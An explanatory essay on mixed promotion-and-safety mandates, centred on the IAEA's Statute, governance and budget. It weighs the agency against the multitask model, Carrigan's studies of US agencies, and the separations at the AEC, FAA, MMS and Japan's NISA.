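# Can an international agency both promote a technology and keep it safe?

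## How one agency came to promote nuclear energy and set its safety standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps countries use nuclear technology, publishes safety standards for it and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It is the best-known example of an agency with a mixed mandate, which many writers call a "dual mandate". Such an agency spreads a technology through assistance, training, equipment, planning help and advocacy (its promotion function). It also works to prevent accidents and harm through standards, reviews, incident reporting and emergency help (its safety function). Critics see this as a conflict of interest, while defenders think each function helps the other. The disagreement now matters outside the nuclear field because some proposals for an international AI agency would have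 it share the benefits of AI as well as set safety rules.

The agency grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eighty-one countries approved its charter, the Statute, three years later, according to *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017), a talk by a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The main attraction for most governments was the technology. *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, *Inspectors for Peace*, gives the impression of a development agency with a small budget and a vague brief. Developing countries disliked the idea of inspections, which some called great-power imperialism, and industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Safety rules met quieter resistance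 because governments considered health and safety their own business.

Maria Rentetzi, who introduces the roundtable, and Angela Creager have argued that the agency set out in its early years to be the main supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines, so that a body of world nuclear law could support a growing industry. On this account, there was no paradox in giving the new agency a safety function, because the industry needed standards in order to spread. A critic could accept the same history and conclude instead that safety entered the agency as a service to promotion.

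### Who directs the agency and what it does

Two bodies of member states make policy. The General Conference meets every year, and each member has one vote. IAEA (2025) counted 180 members, with one more state about to join. The Conference approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, and it can make recommendations on any matter the Statute covers. The Board of Governors, with 35 members, has the authority to carry out the agency's functions and supervises the Director General.

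Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to states because their nuclear sectors are advanced, which matters for any argument about whose interests the agency serves. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any world region those ten leave out. The Conference elects the other 22. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) shows from the archives that developing countries have contested this distribution since before the agency existed. The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, but an amendment from negotiations that ended in 1999 has still not entered into force.

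The Director General heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, for a four-year term and appoints its other officials. The Statute forbids all of them to take instructions from outside the agency, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. Staff and governments jointly prepared the IAEA's *Medium Term Strategy*, which guides the programme and budget from 2024 to 2029.

An appointment in November 2026 tested the rules on independence. Director General Rafael Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear safety regulator, to run the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy. Ukraine, which had sanctioned Ferapontov for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, called the choice unacceptable. Grossi replied that he was appointing an individual, not a country, and pointed to Ferapontov's expertise in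 nuclear safety (ABC News, *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*, 2026). The department's previous head, Mikhail Chudakov, had held senior posts at Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation (Digges, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, 2026). The quarrel is mostly about the war and would probably have broken out over a senior post in a pure safety agency too, so it is weak evidence about mixed mandates. It does show that the agency draws staff from national industries and regulators, whatever the Statute requires of them once they arrive.

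Presenting the annual report for 2024, the IAEA's Director General described three kinds of work: promoting peaceful uses of nuclear science, improving safety and security, and guarding against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The agency promotes nuclear technology largely through technical cooperation, its programme of projects, equipment and training for member states. Much of this work has nothing to do with reactors. Agency experts train cancer doctors in Africa, for example, and help countries fight diseases that pass from animals to people. Once the nuclear power industry became commercial, the agency took on a supporting role, and it now helps governments plan and train staff. Hibbs estimates that about fifty countries considering nuclear power in the years before 2017 used the agency as an important source of information. The agency also advocates nuclear power openly. At the General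 Conference of September 2026, Grossi cited estimates that the world's nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, and called the agency's training and technology transfer indispensable to a level playing field (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) covers conventions, standards, the safety of installations, radiation protection, transport and peer reviews. In a peer review, foreign experts visit a state at its invitation to compare its practice with international standards. The agency now also works to keep nuclear plants safe during war, a task its founders did not plan for. Its staff work at Zaporizhzhia, where local truces have allowed crews to repair the power supply for cooling the reactors. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board about a drone strike that had damaged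 an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates (IAEA, 2026).

Safeguards are checks that nuclear material has not been deliberately diverted to weapons. They are separate from safety, which concerns accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states that year and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. This work earned the agency the nickname "nuclear watchdog".

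### The two provisions at issue

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA's objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to the world's peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. The word "safety" does not appear until Article III, which lists what the agency may do to pursue that objective. The first four items are research and development, supply, the exchange of information and training, and the fifth is safeguards. The sixth, Article III.A.6, authorises the agency to write or adopt "standards of safety for protection of health and minimization of danger".

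A critic can read this as ranking promotion, the agency's purpose, above safety, one of several permitted activities. A defender can answer that the aim in Article II is a contribution to health, and that a reactor that contaminates a province does not make one. Both readings fit the text, which does not show how officials behave when the two aims conflict.

Under Article III.A.6, the agency applies its safety standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment, services or information it has supplied or arranged. It applies them to other operations only on request. Articles XI and XII set out the procedure for projects the agency assists. Before approving a project, the Board must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The agency may then examine the design of a reactor, require the safety measures it prescribes and send inspectors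 to check whether the recipient follows them. If the recipient fails to correct a fault within a reasonable time, the agency may suspend the assistance and take back the equipment.

The drafters thus gave the agency its firmest authority over safety in the places where it was also the promoter. It could make assistance or access depend on meeting safety requirements, an arrangement known as conditionality. Under the same wording, a safety body with no assistance to give would have had nothing to withhold and would have had to wait for states to invite it. This supports those who defend combining the two roles, but only in principle. Hibbs reports that people in the 1950s expected the agency to inspect installations for safety much as it inspects them for safeguards, and that the agency gave up this aim during the 1970s. The Board has never agreed to make the standards legally binding on member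 states.

### Two different dual mandates

Writers who discuss the agency's "dual mandate" often mean promotion and safeguards, not promotion and safety. Roehrlich, for example, argues in her book that offering technology helped the agency keep states inside the safeguards system. Reviewing the book for Rentetzi and colleagues, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi observed that it has relatively little on "the agency's other dual mandate, namely promotion and safety". Roehrlich agreed that safety was not at the forefront of her account. Critics and defenders both confuse the two mandates. The critics whom Hibbs describes complain of a single conflict between promoting nuclear energy and advancing "safety and nonproliferation", as though one argument covered both.

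Promotion poses different risks for safeguards and for safety. The risk for safeguards is that a country receiving assistance can use the technology to make weapons. The standard example is India's 1974 nuclear test, which relied on a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for civilian purposes. The test is good evidence about the proliferation risks of sharing nuclear technology, but it has no bearing on whether an agency that promotes reactors will write weak rules for running them. The risk for safety is that wanting nuclear power to grow may sway officials' judgement, leading them to set a standard too low, soften a review or play down an accident.

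States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, and Hibbs stresses that they have to carry out their safeguards agreements to the letter. States have no comparable legal duty to follow the safety standards. The bargain Hibbs describes between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" traded assistance for safeguards and did not cover safety. The two groups agreed to let the fund for technical cooperation grow alongside the safeguards budget, and in 2017 these stood at about €90 million and €135 million, respectively.

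Evidence about how promotion affects safeguards therefore does not settle how it affects safety, or vice versa. If assistance persuaded many states to join the agency and stay, that would help safeguards a good deal, because most of those states are also subject to binding inspections. It would be only a first step for safety, because the safety standards are voluntary and evidence would still be needed that those states followed them. Critics likewise cannot use a secret weapons programme as proof that the agency neglects reactor safety.

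The main episode that concerns both promotion and safety is the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Higuchi, drawing on Roehrlich, describes how the agency tried to reassure the public about reactors and radiation, and how critics then accused it of favoring nuclear energy over health. The agency responded by making its promotional work less visible. This shows that an agency with a mixed mandate can lose trust when people most need to believe it. The loss of trust does not show whether the agency was in fact biased.

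### What the dispute is about

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on has a second aim or stake that could distort that judgement. The conflict comes from the position itself, and a person can hold such a position for years and act well. People fear that it will lead to capture, in which an agency's safety work shifts toward the interests of those it oversees or promotes. An agency that deals only with safety can also be captured, because it may still depend on the industry for its staff and information, or on a few governments for its budget.

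Critics of the IAEA's arrangement can point out that international nuclear law requires states to keep their own regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Defenders have four replies.

- Nuclear experts are scarce, and the people who know how to build and run a plant are often the ones who know how it fails, so splitting the agency would leave its safety work with fewer of them.
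- Assistance draws states in, including states that would ignore a body offering only rules and criticism.
- An unsafe industry cannot grow, because a serious accident anywhere turns voters and investors against nuclear power everywhere, and so a sincere promoter has its own reasons to care about safety.
- An agency that cannot license, fine or close a plant offers little to capture, which makes the comparison with a national regulator misleading.

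Each of these is a claim about what would change if the two functions were separated. To test them, we can ask whether safety would be better or worse if the IAEA kept its promotional work and a separate body took over the standards, peer reviews, incident reports and emergency help. The new body might write stricter standards and speak more bluntly after an accident. It might also have fewer experts, fewer members and less money. Promotion would continue in any case, at the IAEA and through governments and companies that sell reactors.

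Evidence that the mixed agency does some good safety work does not answer this question, although defenders often stop there. Hibbs describes a four-day IAEA seminar in 2006 for countries newly interested in nuclear power. The head of one East African delegation arrived expecting to have a plant in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. Hibbs offers this as a sign that the agency is prudent, and it is decent evidence, though from only one conversation, that its staff do not simply push reactors on anyone who asks. But a body responsible only for safety could have given the same warning. The story supports the defenders' case only if the delegation would have stayed away from a seminar run by such a body, which is possible but untested.

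After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, and powerful states defeated the idea. This failure counts against the mixed mandate only if a separate safety body would have done better. Those states were protecting their authority over their own plants, and would very likely have resisted a separate body too.

The comparison can draw partly on real cases, because other organisations already do parts of the work. Higuchi lists several in his contribution to Rentetzi and colleagues. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, founded in 1928, issues the basic recommendations on which the IAEA's health and safety manuals are based. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989, lets plant owners consult one another on safety outside government regulation. Neither is a clean test, because the Commission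 leaves it to others to turn its recommendations into rules, and the Association belongs to the companies that own the plants.

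## Why governments separate regulators from promoters, and what separation achieved

Several national governments once ran agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry, and later separated the two jobs. One reason was that promotion earns officials more credit than safety work does. An official who helps to open a power plant or sell a drilling lease can point to the result, and the people who benefit will support the agency when its budget is decided. An inspector who prevents an accident has no such result to point to, because nobody can say which accidents would otherwise have happened, and the company that stopped work for the inspection is unlikely to be grateful. When one organisation does both jobs, time and attention therefore shift toward promotion, even if nobody takes a bribe or decides to neglect safety.

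Until 2010 the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that Congress nearly abolished the agency a little over a decade after its creation in 1982. A 1995 law then encouraged deepwater drilling, and growing lease revenue helped secure the agency's future. Its safety staff could not give Congress a comparable figure for the value of avoiding blowouts.

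### A model of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave this reasoning a mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their main examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, which the tests do not measure.

In a stripped-down version of the model, staff divide their effort between promotion, p, and safety, s. Each unit of promotion earns them a reward a, in pay, praise or career prospects, and each unit of safety earns them b. They choose p and s to maximise

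a·p + b·s − (p²/2 + s²/2 + k·p·s).

The part in brackets is the cost of effort. Its squared terms make each extra unit of work on a task harder than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on one task makes the other harder; if it is negative, work on one makes the other easier. Staff do best when the reward for a little more of each task equals its cost, so that a = p + k·s and b = s + k·p. Solving these for safety effort gives

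s = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²).

Suppose that b is 1 and k is 0.5. Raising the reward for promotion from 1 to 1.5 then cuts safety effort from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed. If k is −0.5, the same rise increases safety effort from 2 to 2.33. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for the IAEA. The dispute over mixed mandates is about whether k is positive or negative. Critics think it is positive because hours are limited and an official who has encouraged a government to build a reactor will find it awkward to then explain that its regulator is not ready. Defenders think it is negative because an engineer who has helped to plan a plant knows where to look for its weaknesses.

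The same formula gives a rough comparison with a separate safety agency, which does no promotion. Since p is zero, its staff choose s = b, which is 1 in this example. That is higher than s in the mixed agency when k is 0.5, and lower when k is −0.5. In practice, separation might also raise b, because managers with only safety work to reward would presumably reward it more. If the tasks do help each other, two agencies could keep some of the benefit by sharing information.

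Splitting the agency is not the only remedy in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best reward for a measurable task when nobody can measure the other task at all and staff do some of it out of professional pride. In the notation used here, it is

a = (Bₚ − k·Bₛ)/(1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²)),

where Bₚ and Bₛ are the benefits to the public of a little more promotion and a little more safety, r is the staff's dislike of risk, and σ² is the error in measuring promotion. When k is positive, the reward for promotion should fall as safety becomes more valuable, and it can reach zero. A government could therefore keep one agency and stop judging its officials by the number of plants or leases they help to bring about.

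Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This is the closest economic theory comes to a general case for separation. But they reach this result by assuming that the cost of effort depends only on the total attention a worker supplies. In the simplified model, this means setting k to 1, the worst value for a mixed agency, at which staff put all their effort into whichever task is rewarded more. Critics of the IAEA can use this conclusion only if they show that promotion and safety compete to a similar degree.

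A regulator can also drift toward one of its tasks when it has no promotional work. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) describes Sharon Gilad's comparison of two financial regulators, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the supervision department of the Bank of Israel. Each had to protect bank customers and keep banks from taking excessive risks. Politicians and the press pushed both toward customer protection, the more visible task. The Israeli regulator resisted, but the British one embraced the change and neglected banks' riskiness, which left the country more exposed to the financial crisis. A body responsible only for nuclear safety could likewise favour whatever safety work attracts attention.

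### Carrigan's tests on US agencies

The best statistical evidence on mixed mandates comes from *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a doctoral dissertation by Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University. From 2002 to 2008, examiners at the White House budget office rated almost every federal programme. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the ratings to give each agency an average score from 0 to 100 for how far its programmes had met their goals.

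Thirty-eight of the agencies ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes. They scored 47.9 points on average, compared with 56.2 for the 95 agencies that did not regulate and 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated. The mixed agencies averaged about 9 points less than all the others taken together. When Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, a fifth of the average mixed agency's score. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same government department.

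The scores are an imperfect measure because officials in George W. Bush's administration awarded them, and conservative agencies scored markedly better. A difference in political leaning about the size of the gap between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior was associated with an 11-point difference in score, more than the effect of a mixed mandate. Carrigan's controls should remove most of that distortion, but they cannot rule out that Congress gives mixed mandates to agencies whose work is already harder.

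Carrigan found that agencies with mixed mandates did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average, and their other programmes 48.2. Critics of mixed mandates usually predict that promotion will thrive as effort shifts away from regulation. The similar scores count against this, but not decisively, because the examiners scored programmes against agreed goals. An agency that had grown timid could have proposed modest regulatory goals and met them.

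Carrigan's alternative explanation is confusion about priorities. In staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29% of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in other agencies. Agencies whose staff were clearer about this tended to score better. But accounting for the survey answers reduced the 9.5-point gap only to 8.2, and the answers explained nothing further once Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

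In a later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. The Social Security Administration faced this conflict in the late 1970s, when staff who had been helping people to claim pensions had to start judging claims for disability benefit, which put the agency under severe strain.

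If the same pattern holds for international bodies, much of the IAEA's promotional work should do little harm to safety. Training cancer doctors does not create a conflict of interest over power reactors. The conflict arises when staff both encourage a government's nuclear power programme and judge its safety. Moving only the promotion of nuclear power to another body would then bring most of the benefit of a full split, while leaving the medical and agricultural projects at the IAEA.

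Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, the book that grew out of the dissertation, distinguishes an agency's goals from the tasks that serve them. Two goals can conflict while their tasks depend on each other. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sets interest rates and also supervises banks, and its defenders told Congress in 2010 that close contact with banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy. Where tasks need this much coordination, one agency with conflicting goals can still do better than two agencies with clear ones, so Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always divide mixed agencies.

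An agency can try to get the benefits of both arrangements by putting walls between its departments. Carrigan and Poole warn that walls that reduce conflict also tend to stop staff from sharing what they know. This is a problem for anyone who defends the IAEA by saying both that its promotional and safety staff work in different departments and that they learn from each other, because greater separation is likely to reduce that learning.

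All of this evidence comes from American domestic agencies, including the tax service and the managers of public land. It compares different agencies over the same few years, so it cannot show what happens to an agency when a government splits it. The best evidence for that is the history of agencies that governments have split.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, as Carrigan recounts, critics complained that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a serious accident or limit the harm from one, and they blamed its dual role for this. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

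The new regulator took over the old agency's regulatory staff and rules. In 1979, four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The complete legal separation had therefore not changed how officials thought in its first four years.

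American plants ran more safely over the following two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the improvement followed the Three Mile Island accident more closely than it followed the split, and came after the regulator had tightened its rules and the industry had set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Separation may still have helped, because an agency responsible for promoting nuclear power might have resisted some of the new rules.

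### The Federal Aviation Administration's promotional duty, 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for both encouraging civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been slow to act on the airline's poor record because it wanted low-cost carriers to succeed. Congress responded that autumn with a provision headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

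The provision changed less than its heading suggests. It made safety the highest priority and removed a reference to developing air commerce from one of the FAA's guiding aims. But the FAA was still legally required to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and Congress did not create a new agency. The lawmakers who settled the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to require any change in the FAA's organisation or functions.

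The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by about 80% in the decade from 1998. The new wording probably explains little of that drop, since it changed so little of what the FAA did. Officials, airlines and manufacturers did much of the work through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, where they studied accident data together and agreed on remedies. This closer cooperation with the industry is roughly what defenders of mixed mandates would recommend.

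The change also did not prevent later failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Congressional investigators blamed the agency for weak oversight. A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's engineers can come to share the manufacturer's view, even if it has no legal duty to promote the industry.

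### The Minerals Management Service, 2010–11

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, blamed the structure of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions". He announced its break-up within about a month of the explosion. By October 2011 one office collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

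Part of this diagnosis looks wrong. Carrigan and Poole point out that the tax collectors and the offshore staff of the MMS already worked under different managers and had little to do with each other. Before the spill, reformers had complained that the two groups were too separate. The fees that the agency kept from oil companies came from leases that were not yet producing, so it would have earned more by slowing the companies down, although some critics said the fees made it lenient.

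The complaint about leasing and safety is better supported. The agency's offshore side handled both, and two investigations after the spill found that its focus on oil and gas development might have weakened environmental protection.

Separation did not quickly produce a strong regulator. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the safety bureau was still investigating incidents under procedures from before the disaster. The bureau had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it. It had also undone a 2011 reform under which environmental staff reported to headquarters instead of regional managers. A year later GAO blamed the bureau's leadership for limited progress on its internal reforms. The bureau carried out the 2016 recommendations, but that took about five more years.

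The accident figures are mixed. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports that offshore injuries fell from 239 in 2009 to 164 in 2021. Losses of well control, the kind of event that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, numbered three in 2009, nine in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021. Per hour worked, they were almost twice as frequent in 2021 as at the 2013 peak. BSEE (2024) reported that this rate had stayed high since 2021 and that the rate of fires reached its highest level in 2023. BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics* shows that injuries had risen back to 223 in 2024, though only one person died.

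None of these figures is a reliable test of whether the split improved safety. Companies supplied their safety data voluntarily before 2010, and BSEE (2025) considers the earlier data less complete. According to the National Academies, injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Blowouts on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon are so rare that a decade without another would be likely under almost any regulatory arrangement.

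The National Academies' report judged that, overall, offshore work had become safer since 2010. Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil* lists the creation of the safety bureau among the improvements in the report. But the government had also tightened the rules on well control and blowout preventers and made safety management systems compulsory, so we can't tell from the totals how much the new structure contributed.

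In July 2026 the US government partly reversed the split. An order in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts leasing and safety enforcement back into one bureau and leaves revenue collection separate. The department argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems for an overlapping workforce, and that a single bureau can consider safety at every stage from leasing to decommissioning. It adds that the root causes of the 2010 disaster were mainly failures by companies, and that the stricter rules will stay in force.

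That last argument proves little, because a regulator's job is to catch companies' failures. After the disaster, an independent commission and the department's own reviewers called for fundamental reforms, including separate safety oversight, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators now fear for safety and environmental oversight. Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's auditors to examine whether the department is "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. They also object to a proposed 20% cut in the two bureaus' staff, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, which describes their letter.

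The order keeps separate the two functions that already had little to do with each other inside the MMS and reunites the two that most concerned investigators. It could eventually provide a useful comparison with the years of separation, but if the staff cuts go ahead, nobody will be able to tell whether a later decline in safety came from the merger or from having fewer inspectors.

### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, 2012

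From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for lax oversight. Officials moved between the two bodies. The head of NISA was a longtime ministry bureaucrat, and the ministry's vice minister had once run NISA. Over fifty years, about 70 senior officials had retired from the ministry or its predecessor and taken executive posts at power companies, according to The Japan Times' *Nuke regulatory reform easier said than done*. The minister, Banri Kaieda, called it "extremely regrettable" that Japan had not separated NISA earlier. He also admitted that Japan had made poor use of advice from the IAEA, which had asked for clearer roles in a 2007 review.

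In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. The law that created it barred its staff, in principle, from moving to the bodies that promote nuclear power. The following year the new regulator issued much tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing plants. Most reactors stayed shut for years while their owners tried to comply. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first such refusal under the new standards.

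Japan is the clearest case of a regulator becoming stricter after a split. It does not show that the split made accidents less likely, since serious accidents are rare and Japan had few reactors running. Fukushima would have pushed any Japanese regulator to toughen its rules, but a ministry that wanted the reactors back in service would have found it harder to keep so many closed. The refusal at Tsuruga also came thirteen years after the accident, when the first shock had long passed.

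At the time of the reform, Hideaki Shiroyama, a specialist in nuclear regulation at the University of Tokyo, told The Japan Times that Japan needed regulators who were competent as well as independent. Most people who understood nuclear power had worked for reactor makers or utilities, and a new agency would have to recruit from that small group.

Japan's experience and the American cases suggest that separation can make it easier for a regulator to be strict, but does not guarantee strictness or supply the skills a regulator needs. None of the four cases proves that the new structure by itself reduced accidents. All four also involved a national regulator with power over companies, which the IAEA does not have.

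### The rule for states and the charge against the IAEA

International law requires states to separate nuclear regulation from promotion, even if the evidence that this reduces accidents is uncertain. Under Article 8(2) of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants on land, each party must take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulatory body and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The wording leaves governments plenty of room to decide what counts as effective. Japan was a party to the Convention for the whole of NISA's existence, although NISA, its nuclear safety regulator, sat within the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

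The IAEA's own safety standard, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, last revised in 2016, requires governments to keep the regulator functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions, and to avoid giving it any responsibility that might conflict with regulating safety. A duty to promote nuclear power would be such a responsibility.

The legal requirement to separate regulators from promoters does not apply to the IAEA, though critics accuse the agency of exempting itself from a rule it presses on everyone else. The Convention on Nuclear Safety defines a regulatory body as one with the legal authority to grant licences and to regulate how operators site, design, build and run nuclear installations. The IAEA has no general authority of this kind. It does not license power plants, and a state's own regulator decides whether a reactor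 may run. The agency's safety requirements on independence are also addressed to governments.

This reply is a little too simple, partly because the Statute gives the agency something like a licensing power over the projects it assists. The agency can review their safety and suspend its help. For those projects, the same organisation supplies the technology and judges whether its use is safe, which is close to the position of a national regulator with a promotional mandate.

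The reason for separating regulators from promoters also applies beyond licensing. The IAEA's standards and peer reviews are valuable only if its judgement is sound, and a stake in the industry's growth can bias that judgement just as it can bias a licensing decision.

The IAEA's promotional and safety departments report to the same Director General and Board, although a different deputy director general runs each. The agency can cite this division as a safeguard, but NISA similarly called itself a "special institution" that was effectively independent of its ministry, and this did not satisfy its critics. At the IAEA's conference after Fukushima, Yukiya Amano, the agency's head at the time, insisted that national regulators must be "genuinely independent". A safety department under a Director General who campaigns for nuclear power would have trouble meeting that standard.

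The IAEA tells governments that good intentions are no substitute for the right structure, so it cannot defend its own structure with the common argument that its staff mean well. It has to show that the risk of bias is smaller in its case, or that separating the two roles would do more harm than combining them. The charge of inconsistency does not prove that the agency's safety work is biased.

The IAEA's lack of licensing power only partly helps with the first of these. A lenient licence endangers the people who live near one plant, but many countries can adopt a lenient international standard into their rules. An experienced national regulator can notice the weakness and set a stricter rule. A country building its first reactor is much less able to do so, and the IAEA offers such countries the most help with starting a nuclear programme.

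## Sharing scarce experts between promotion and safety

Splitting the IAEA could make its safety work worse if there are too few experts for two agencies. Judging whether a reactor site can withstand an earthquake, or whether a hospital has shielded a radiation source properly, takes years of training and usually some time in a plant or laboratory. A new safety body would recruit from the same small group of experts as the IAEA, so both might have weaker teams. They would also duplicate laboratories, databases and contacts in national governments.

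Defenders add that helping a country teaches experts where its programme is weak. An engineer who helps to plan its first reactor may discover that the regulator has three employees, or that nobody has surveyed the site for geological faults. Safety reviewers in another organisation might never hear about these problems. This knowledge is hard to buy, but the benefit depends on staff passing it on.

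### A staffing example

Suppose promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe both require experts in four fields: earthquakes, reactor physics, control systems and radiation protection. In each field, safety work would fill 60% of one person's year and promotional work the other 40%. Each expert costs €150,000 a year. An agency that does both kinds of work can hire four people and use all their time. Two separate agencies that cannot hire part-time staff would need eight, at an extra €600,000 a year, because each must cover all four fields.

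If the workload were ten times as large, safety work would need six experts in each of the four fields and promotion would need four. Two separate agencies would employ 24 and 16 experts, and a mixed agency would employ the same total of 40, so sharing would not reduce the number of experts needed. It does so only where neither function can keep a specialist fully occupied.

Suppose governments ask the small agency for more help planning reactors while its budget stays frozen. Its managers raise promotional work from 40% to 60% of each expert's time. The agency still has four experts and costs the same, but the share of their time spent on safety falls from 60% to 40%, a drop of one third.

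| Arrangement | Experts | Yearly cost | Expert-years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agencies, no sharing | 8 | €1.2 million | 2.4, with 1.6 to spare |
| One agency, safety time protected | 4 | €0.6 million | 2.4 |
| One agency, promotion takes priority | 4 | €0.6 million | 1.6 |
| Safety agency lends experts to promoter | 4 | €0.6 million, plus contract costs | 2.4 |

A mixed agency that neglects safety is as cheap on paper as one that protects it, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of safety work constant. The last row shows that two agencies can share experts if the safety agency employs them and the other agency pays for some of their time.

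### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA's Department of Nuclear Energy helps governments plan, build and run nuclear plants. Its Department of Nuclear Safety and Security writes standards, organises peer reviews and prepares for emergencies. The Department of Technical Cooperation manages assistance projects but relies on the specialist departments for the technical work.

Two officials share responsibility for a typical project, according to the IAEA's *Project roles and responsibilities*. A programme management officer in the technical cooperation department oversees a country's projects and their delivery. A technical officer judges whether the project is technically sound, prepares expert visits and training, and specifies the equipment. The safety department is one of the departments that supply this expertise, so its staff work directly on assistance. The Department of Safeguards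 has the narrower role of checking the programme for proliferation risks before approval.

According to the IAEA vacancy notice *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)*, the safety department's Division of Nuclear Installation Safety sets standards, supports technical cooperation and provides safety reviews. An engineer there could help write a standard, learn on a project why a small regulator cannot apply it, and propose a clearer version. But the division could also end up reviewing arrangements that its own staff had recommended. Moving it to a separate safety agency would not remove this problem, which comes from combining advice with review.

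The energy and safety departments have similar budgets. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €47.7 million of the 2026 regular budget to nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science, and €42.8 million to safety and security. Managing technical cooperation gets €31.1 million, and verification, which is mostly safeguards work, gets €171.4 million. The regular budget comes mainly from member states' compulsory contributions. The agency plans for the equivalent of about 1,405 full-time professional staff and 869 support staff.

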